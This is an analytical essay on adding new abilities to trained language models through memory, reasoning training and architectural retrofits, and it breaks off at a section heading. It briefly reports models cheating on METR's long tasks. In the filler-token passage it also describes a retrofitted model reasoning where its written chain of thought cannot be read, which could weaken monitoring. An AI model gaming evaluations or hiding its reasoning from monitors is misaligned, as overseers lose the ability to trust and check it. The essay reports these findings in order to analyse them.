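Adding tools can make an agent lose some of its old abilities. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents more and more tools, written skills and specialist helpers without changing their weights. Some agents then failed at tasks they had previously solved. The largest drop came after adding helpers, and was 34.7% on the paper's measure of retained performance. A developer can always undo an addition that leaves the weights alone, but the system may still perform worse while the addition is in place.

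### Whether better notes would be enough

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that AI might manage without a human kind of memory, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Large context windows, good search and stronger models could be enough for practical purposes. Kumar (2026), who writes for the agent software company Hatchery, supports this view in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*. Kumar let agents search the raw logs of their own past work. This beat specialised memory systems on the main memory benchmarks and worked better with stronger models. Dreaming added nothing for strong models.

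Anthropic's results differ somewhat on that last point. On 25 questions about a large collection of company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria with both a wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. Organising the stored information in advance seems to help mainly when an answer depends on many documents, but 25 questions are too few to say by how much.

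Some products already retain a user's taste in prose between sessions, an ability Patel found missing in 2025. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the writing agent Spiral reads its maker's editorial principles and the user's voice from memory and scores its drafts against both.

A counterargument is that text in the context window can only combine concepts the model already has. A note that a client hates long introductions works because the model already has the concept of an introduction. If a job depends on a distinction the model has never learned to make, a description may not be enough to teach it, as in Patel's saxophone example. Changing the weights could in principle form the new concept.

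Some evidence suggests that models don't get the full benefit of notes unless they are trained to use them. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from Engram, a company that works on AI memory, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a fixed set of good notes and then trained them with reinforcement learning to use those notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat leading models that had the same notes. The improvement lasted when the notes changed, so the training had taught the models a general skill of using notes. But a developer could teach that skill once and keep adding new lessons as text, which is much easier than updating the weights after every lesson.

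Notes are therefore useful to the extent that people can put a job into words or code. The Continual-ARC agents saved a skill successfully when they could write it as a program. Facts about a database, house style and office procedure are also easy to write down, and memory already supplies a good part of what was missing in these areas. Judgement about people, or about which of several plausible explanations is right, is harder to record. *Continual Learning Bench* cannot show whether changing the weights would improve such judgement more, because its researchers have so far tested only systems that keep their memory in text.

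### How fast a memory system reaches users

A company can add memory to a model it already sells as soon as the software is ready. In September 2025 Anthropic offered developers a memory tool and a feature that clears old material from the context window. Together they improved performance by 39% on the company's internal test of searching for information over many steps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that on 6 May 2026 the company announced a feature called dreaming for Managed Agents, its service that runs agents on Anthropic's own machines.

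According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, developers store the data on their own systems and choose where to keep it. They also have to decide who can read and change it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a version in which many agents can share one store, so one agent's lesson or mistake could reach all of a company's agents the same day. The service therefore logs which agent and session each memory came from and lets developers undo changes.

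A new memory also starts out empty. Even if every customer received it in the same week, an agent would become more useful only as it collected lessons about its customer's work, at a pace that depended on the job. A company with years of searchable records could speed this up by letting its agents read them. A sudden improvement across all deployed agents is more likely to come from an addition that improves a model's answers immediately.

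## Reasoning training: a missing ability added to existing models

The closest precedent for such an addition is the training that produced reasoning models in 2024 and 2025. It gave ordinary transformers an ability that some researchers thought they could not have. In early 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan on their own. In one of the group's tests, a model must find the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The best ordinary model solved 62.6% of these puzzles, but almost none when the researchers replaced the key words with unrelated ones. In September 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the original puzzles and 52.8% of the reworded ones.

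### How the training works

Reasoning models come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks them and rewards those that end in the right answer. Training then makes the tokens in successful solutions more probable and those in failed ones less probable.

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version that compares each solution with the others written for the same problem. If solution *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

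*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The size of the score determines how strongly the training pushes.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. So the method needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally.

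Reasoning training doesn't need anyone to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, rewarded only correct answers and a simple layout. During training, the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Reasoning models still work this way after training. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, so part of the improvement requires extra computation for every question.

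### DeepSeek-R1 before and after

OpenAI published little about how it made o1. DeepSeek published its recipe and the weights of R1, which makes R1 the best-documented case.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of which are used for each token. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, puts the added training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, which is 5.3% of the V3 total. Neither total covers failed experiments or salaries. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of the added hours. It ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for about 5.3 million solutions in all.

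R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model, starting with some readable examples and using two rounds of reinforcement learning and a round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. The table compares R1 with the chat version of V3.

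| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The comparison somewhat understates the effect, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the chat version of V3 on solutions from an earlier R1 model. Even so, scores roughly doubled on competition mathematics and programming problems, and rose by only a few points on factual recall and general knowledge. DeepSeek reported that R1 was worse than V3 at calling outside software, long conversations and role-play. Judged by reused weights and preserved abilities, R1 is clearly an addition, though an imperfect one because of these losses.

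### A thousand worked solutions

Once one model could reason, other developers could copy the behaviour with very little training. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 problems and chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing Alibaba model, on a Google reasoning model's worked solutions to those problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

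The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. AIME has only 30 questions, so these scores are 8, 15 and 17 correct answers, but the model also gained about 9 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as much computing and produced no better results overall. Training on a random thousand examples produced worse results than training on the chosen thousand.

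DeepSeek found the same with its own solutions. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on R1's output, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Any model can train on worked solutions because they are text, so reasoning was easier to transfer between models than most changes to the weights.

### How quickly it spread

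OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and Google offered an experimental reasoning model in December. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, R1 followed on 20 January 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, Alibaba's Qwen3 on 28 April and Magistral, from the French company Mistral, on 10 June.

The ability took a little over five months to reach Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and nine to reach Mistral. That is fast for a method whose inventor kept the details secret, but a company can ship a memory feature in a few weeks. Each developer had to build problem sets, checking programs and software for running millions of attempts. The dates show only when customers could first use a reasoning model. Most companies sold it alongside their older models, which they left unchanged.

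### A step or a steeper slope

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Before reasoning models, the best score was rising by about 6 points a year, so DeepSeek gained roughly a year of ordinary progress by adding reasoning training to V3. It released R1 just 25 days after V3.

The step was smaller for the field as a whole. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year. When o1-preview came out, the first line was at about 132.6 and the second at about 137.3. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. That is far less than the ten years AI Impacts looks for, and less than the jump in computer chess.

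By 9 June 2026, the last date in the fit, the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 143.7 if it had continued. That gap equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate, and about three-quarters of it comes from the faster climb since 2024. The old line may not show what would have happened without reasoning training, because companies moved money and researchers to it from pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

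Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of progress. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data do not firmly establish a jump. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though the researchers had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

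The cause is also uncertain. Over the same few months, companies began to use more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning of every kind. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so if that date is right, something else started the acceleration.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, then fits a curve that relates those times to a model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts the model has an even chance of success. Task length refers to the time people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in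 minutes.

This measure also shows a steeper slope. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up without any very large jump.

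Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025, so the leading models had only recently passed this easier range. The human testers' times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how those times were treated, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves changed considerably.

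### The newest figures

By 2026 the leading models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

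METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies on The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

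Models have improved faster in mathematics than on broad measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives it a record 170 on a mathematics version of Epoch's index. On the software version it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Despite the mathematics record, its score on the overall index was 166, close to the reasoning trend line's value of 165.8 for mid-September.

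Results are weaker still where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from index scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

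AI's own contribution to research is probably a second cause of the latest part of the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings, reporting that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on. If the assessment is right, reasoning training may have indirectly helped produce the recent speed-up by making models useful to the people who build them. That would be a large effect for a cheap addition, though it took more than a year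 to appear.

### Did the training create the ability?

A latent ability is one that a model already has but doesn't show until something draws it out. Researchers disagree about how much reasoning ability was latent in the base models.

The main evidence comes from giving a model many attempts at each problem. Its pass-at-*k* score is the share of problems that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

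1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first success rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The researchers compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On one set of science and mathematics problems,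 a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already find sometimes, and had even narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did widen that range.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supported the same view with a more surprising result. Rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on 500 problems by about 21 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Random rewards failed on models from other families, and later work suggested that Qwen had seen many of the test problems in pretraining. On newly generated problems, only accurate rewards helped. These results suggest that some of the most striking early gains came from one unusually well-prepared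 family of models.

One reply is that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is quite possible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an AI grader to count only correct answers reached by sound reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base model did produce valid solutions, so guessing explains only part of their result.

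Another reply is that the early experiments were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded almost every time on some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, and it was very small.

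For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning increased the range of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts only when the training problems were just beyond what it had mastered. It could also help a model apply a skill in a new setting, provided pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. Both camps can therefore be right, depending on how hard the training problems are for the model.

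The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from much larger models, without controlled comparisons. A model that helps to solve an open problem has produced something that was not in its training text, which is hard to call recall. But its base model might have found the same proof once in a billion attempts, and nobody has tested this. Epoch's trend line doesn't settle the question either. If reasoning training had only brought out a fixed amount of latent ability, the index should have jumped and then returned to its old slope, and it didn't. But companies also kept improving their base models, which would have added more latent ability to bring out. According to an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026, too little is public about post-training compute to work out how fast that part of the process is improving.

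The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of completing it. At 99% per step, the chance is 60%. Training that only made each step more reliable would look like a new ability to anyone who gave the model the whole task.

### What was latent and what might not be

R1 cost little to train because its base model, V3, had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. V3 was trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, code and written argument, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Earlier, the company had tried the same kind of reinforcement learning on two much smaller models and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. Users had also been able to get some reasoning by prompting for it step by step, as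 CSET's account of absorbed additions describes. s1 is the extreme case, since its 1,000 examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

An addition that takes little computing can produce a large gain at once only if the base model has this kind of store to draw on. Otherwise the training has to build the ability, which takes more data and computing and usually improves the model gradually. The reasoning models went through both phases, first a quick gain equal to months of progress and then a longer period of improvement that took much more computing.

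It is unclear how much latent ability for continual learning existing models have. They already learn from examples within a conversation, and Engram's experiment with notes suggests that training can draw out more of that skill. But pretraining data contain few detailed records of one person getting better at a job over several months. Models with frozen weights also can't learn by updating them in use, so developers have no occasional successes at this to reward until some mechanism for changing the weights exists. Even then, practice would be slow, because an attempt to learn a job might last weeks and end without a clear right answer. R1-Zero, by contrast, made 5.3 million attempts at problems that a program could mark immediately.

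## Installing new parts in a trained network

Reasoning training left the transformer's architecture unchanged, but a missing ability might need components that a transformer doesn't have. Developers can sometimes add these to a trained network instead of training a new one from scratch. Researchers have modified trained networks to run the same layers several times, pass information between tokens in a new way, attend to fewer tokens and generate many tokens at once. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) gives another example, converting an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

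### The common recipe

Engineers can add a new part to a trained transformer because its layers all read and write the same running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer calculates an update and adds it to the list, and a new part can do the same.

Developers first choose which trained layers to keep. They then try to connect the new part so that it barely changes the output at first. One way is to multiply its contribution by a number *g* that starts at zero:

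*y* = *f*(*x*) + *g* · *h*(*x*),

where *f* is the existing layer, *h* is the new part and *x* is what they both read. At the start, the network gives exactly its old answers. Training then moves *g* away from zero if the new part helps.

If *g* and *h*(*x*) both start at zero, neither ever changes, because training adjusts *g* in proportion to *h*(*x*) and the weights inside *h* in proportion to *g*. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) describes an early experiment that failed partly for this reason.

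Developers often train the new part alone at first, with the old weights frozen, so that it learns to imitate whatever it will replace. Then they train the whole network together. Cutting out layers immediately makes the output worse, and the first stretch of training only recovers the lost quality.

### Running the same layers again

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so to work on a problem for longer it has to write more text. A looped network can run some of its layers again instead. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three trained models of about a billion weights each. They divided the layers into an opening *P*, a repeated block *R* and an ending *C*:

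*e* = *P*(*x*),  *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁),  output = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

Here *x* is the text, *sᵢ* is the state after loop *i*, and *r* is the number of loops. The state starts as random noise, and the block receives the opening's result *e* on every loop.

One of the models, TinyLlama, had 22 layers. The researchers deleted six and kept four for the opening, eight for the repeated block and four for the ending. They trained the result on 26 billion tokens of web text to repair it, then on another 26 billion that included mathematics and general instructions. These 52 billion tokens were 1.7% of the 3 trillion used in TinyLlama's pretraining. The repeated block ran four times on average during training, so each token took about 1.8 times as much compute as in the original model. The retrofit therefore used roughly 3% of the original training compute.

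With 32 loops, the new model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 45.2% after training on the same extra data. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 44.8% and 44.4% respectively. A looped model that skipped the repair stage scored only 39.4% on MMLU.

The looped model achieved this with 27% fewer weights but needed far more computation to answer. At 32 loops, each token passes through 4 + 32 × 8 + 4 = 264 layers, 12 times as many as in the original model. With a single loop, the looped model scored only 26.5% on GSM8K.

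The same approach has worked on a small model that reads images as well as text. Iyengar, Geiger and Kühne (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision–Language Models from Pretrained Backbones*, also removed six layers and looped eight of the rest, and trained the language part on 60 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 58.1% on nine visual tests, against 55.8% for the full original with the same extra training. Removing the layers without looping gave an average of 52.4%, so the improvement came from the loops. Running more loops than in training brought no further gain.

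### Teaching a loop one skill, and then another

Shapiro tested how little training a loop needs by retrofitting Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, to repeat the middle 12 of its 24 layers. One version trained those 12 layers and the connection between loops, a total of 180.6 million active weights. The other froze every original weight and trained 6.01 million new ones, in the connection and in small matrices added beside the frozen layers.

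The model was trained on a puzzle in which Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve and so on, and it had to work out who comes a given number of steps after Ben. Training first graded the model's state after every loop, so that each loop would carry out one step. Later, training graded only the final answer, but the model kept working step by step. When Shapiro made it run past the answer, it went on to the correct next name 93% of the time, which suggests that it had learned a procedure and was not just looking up answers.

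The training puzzles had up to eight steps, and the 1,792 test puzzles had up to 14. The larger version solved 84.0% and the smaller one 83.8%. The smaller version was slightly better up to 11 steps and worse beyond that. A model of the same size that Shapiro had fine-tuned to write out its steps solved 72.1%. It was nearly perfect up to ten steps but solved only 2.5% of the longer puzzles. The larger looped version solved 53.1% of those longer puzzles and was 7.6 times as fast on 14-step puzzles.

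The skill did not transfer well without further training. When Shapiro reworded the puzzles as everyday sentences about handing over a token or following a chain of contacts, both versions solved only 16% to 20%. After training on such sentences, the larger version reached 86% and 79% on the two wordings. The loop gave the smaller version a head start. After 3,000 steps of training on the token wording, it solved 60.3% of the reworded puzzles, while a fresh copy without the puzzle skill solved 41.7%. It also did much better on the contacts wording, which neither had trained on.

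Adding a second skill was much harder. The model could learn to apply the rule backwards when it trained on that alone, solving 63 of 64 test problems, but Shapiro found no way to add this skill while keeping both the first one and the model's general abilities. In the smaller version, 100 steps of training on the new skill cut accuracy to 9.4% on the worst-affected group of old puzzles, and the model still solved only 2 of 64 new ones. Freezing the original weights let Shapiro recover the original model at any time, but it did not stop the new part from forgetting.

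The model also could not reliably choose the right number of loops. It was right 98.8% of the time when Shapiro set the correct number, but a controller trained to choose the number got it right only 9.1% of the time. Extra loops also reduced accuracy outside the puzzle. An earlier version matched the original model on a science test with one loop, but got fewer than half as many questions right with eight.

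These results come from one very small model, and larger models may have more capacity for several skills. Still, a model that learns on the job would have to learn many skills in sequence, and this retrofit failed at the second skill.

### Carrying a state from one token to the next

Attention lets a layer use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so the finished result for one token never reaches the early layers when they process the next token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model has to write some of them out as tokens.

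Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, added a second running list to remove this limit. If *A* is the usual list, *B* is the new one and *f* is either of a layer's two steps, the modified network calculates

*u* = *r*₁*A* + *r*₂*B*,  *y* = *f*(*u*),  *A* ← *A* + *y*,  *B* ← *B* + *sy*.

After the last layer, the network rescales *B* and passes it to the next token. At first *r*₁ = 1, *r*₂ = 0 and *s* = 1, so every step writes to *B* but none reads it, and the model behaves exactly as before. The researchers used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has 4.2 billion weights in 32 layers. Each of the 64 steps adds three weights and the rescaling adds 2,560, for a total of 2,752.

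The researchers trained the modified model on 3 billion tokens of general text and then 2 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Training normally processes all the tokens in a text at once, but in this model each token depends on the result from the one before. The researchers therefore ran through the text six times during fine-tuning, with each pass using the carried lists from the previous pass. This made fine-tuning about 2.9 times slower. They also trained a control model without the second list on the same text.

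| Competition | Control | With the second list |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 47.7% | 60.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 87.0% | 91.8% |

The new model's solutions were also 9% to 16% shorter. On five other tests, including general knowledge and science, it gained 1.5 points overall.

Part of the advantage came from extra compute. On competition mathematics, the new model was still 3.6 points ahead after a quarter of the fine-tuning data, even though the control had by then used 1.4 times as much compute. On the other five tests, the two models were level when given equal compute. Reinforcement learning reduced the lead on competition mathematics from 7.5 points to 4.2. The new model had no lead when the fine-tuning data was a small, repeated set. The result is a solid gain in one field, on one base model.

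How the new part connects to the old network made a large difference. Cai and colleagues also tried to retrofit three earlier designs that feed results back between tokens. These designs, developed mainly for pretraining, put the carried information into the existing list. Two of them achieved at most 40% of the new method's reduction in prediction error, and the third made the error slightly worse. A good architecture can therefore work poorly as a retrofit, perhaps because a network that trains with the feedback for longer can adapt to it better.

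In another experiment, researchers replaced part of the written reasoning in the training data with meaningless filler tokens. The modified model scored 21% on GSM8K when it had to answer immediately and 40% when it first processed 1,024 fillers. A standard model with the same training gained nothing from the fillers, and erasing the carried list removed the modified model's gain. That model was evidently reasoning where nobody could read it. Some safety methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and an addition this small could make them less reliable.

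### Replacing attention in large models

The largest retrofits change attention to make models cheaper to run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek added sparse attention to a later version of V3, the base model for R1. A small new part, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in 62.

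DeepSeek first froze the rest of the network and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens the existing attention weighted most heavily. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole network on another 943.7 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the original pretraining at 14.8 trillion tokens, so the conversion used about 6.4% as many tokens. DeepSeek saw no substantial loss on its benchmarks, and the converted model scored four points higher on one outside test of long texts. People who compared the two models' answers rated them about equally.

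The Chinese company Zhipu AI then installed the same kind of attention in a model with 744 billion weights, using far less data. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the main stage took 20 billion tokens, compared with 28.5 trillion for all of the base model's training. The sparse version did better on two of four long-text tests, tied on one and scored 3.3 points lower on the fourth. After identical fine-tuning, the sparse and original versions performed equally well. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two-stage method in a model that also handles images. Zhipu's report appeared about five months after DeepSeek released its first sparse model, so companies could copy the design quickly, but each had to install it in its own network.

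Sparse attention calculates attention in the standard way, but over fewer tokens. Linear attention, like Mamba, keeps only a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so it loses some details. Zhipu tested several kinds of attention that need less computation, using each to replace half of the attention layers in a 9-billion-parameter model and training each version on 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, the best linear version scored 8.3 points below the original at 128,000 tokens. Another version, whose replacement layers used only nearby text, scored 5.7 points below the original when Zhipu used a search to choose which layers to replace, and 30.4 points below when the replacements alternated with full-attention layers. The linear version beat the original by 4.5 points at the same length on a test of learning from examples in the context window.

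A longer conversion can do better. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes a 9-billion-weight model with linear attention in three-quarters of its layers and sparse attention in the rest. It averaged 76.5% on standard tests, against 76.1% for a related full-attention model, but scored 5.7 points lower on one hard knowledge test. The conversion took about 2 trillion tokens, 25% of what training a comparable model from scratch would take. The starting model was unfinished, so much of this was training that any new model would need. The first step of fitting the linear layers took only 1.3 billion tokens.

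LoLCATs, which needs relatively little training data, used 40 million tokens to convert a model with 8 billion weights, and its developers scaled it up to a model with 405 billion. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that LoLCATs' developers tested long texts on only one dataset, at 8,000 tokens. A low token count is more impressive when the converted model is tested on tasks as demanding as those the original was meant to handle.

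A retrofit can also create work later in development, because changing the base model may mean repeating the post-training that made it useful. DeepSeek installed sparse attention in the base model and then repeated post-training, with a budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Much of that budget paid for new abilities rather than the conversion.

### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, using the text on both sides. They can be faster than models that write one token at a time. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models trained from scratch have mostly had 8 billion weights or fewer. It describes converting existing models with 16 billion and 100 billion weights into diffusion models.

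An ordinary model is already a diffusion model that fills in a block of one token, so the method enlarges the block in stages from 1 token to 4,096, trains the model at that size, and then shrinks the block to make the model efficient to run. The smaller converted model averaged 64.3% on a broad set of tests, against 65.8% for its counterpart in the original family. The larger one averaged 73.2%, against 72.2%. Both did worse on some individual tests. The smaller model fell from 47.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, and the larger one from 67.1% to 62.0% on graduate-level science questions. The converted models also had their own post-training, which accounts for some of the differences in both directions.

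*TiDAR* (2025), which combines diffusion with ordinary token-by-token writing, trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 150 billion more tokens, about 0.4% of the 36 trillion used in pretraining. *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) used far less training. It froze all the original weights, added 4% to 6% more, and trained on at most 102.4 million tokens, which took about four hours on one chip. All four of the resulting models could fill in blanks, but they wrote much worse text than the originals. Their text had a perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds it (lower is better), of 8.3 to 11.1, compared with 2.2 to 3.0 for the original models.

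The table compares conversions with known token counts. The shares for GLM-9B and BYOD assume about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining for the GLM model and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, one of the four models in BYOD.

| Conversion | Extra tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama to a looped network | 52 billion | 1.7% | 6 points better on school mathematics, with 12 times the computation per token |
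| DeepSeek-V3.2, sparse attention | 946 billion | 6.4% | About equal |
| GLM-5, sparse attention | 23 billion, with warm-up | 0.08% | About equal |
| GLM-9B, half linear attention | 190 billion | About 2% | 8.3 points worse on RULER |
| MiniCPM-SALA, linear and sparse attention | 2 trillion | 25% | About equal on average |
| BYOD, diffusion | 0.1 billion | Under 0.001% | Much worse text |

### Retrofitted and natively trained networks

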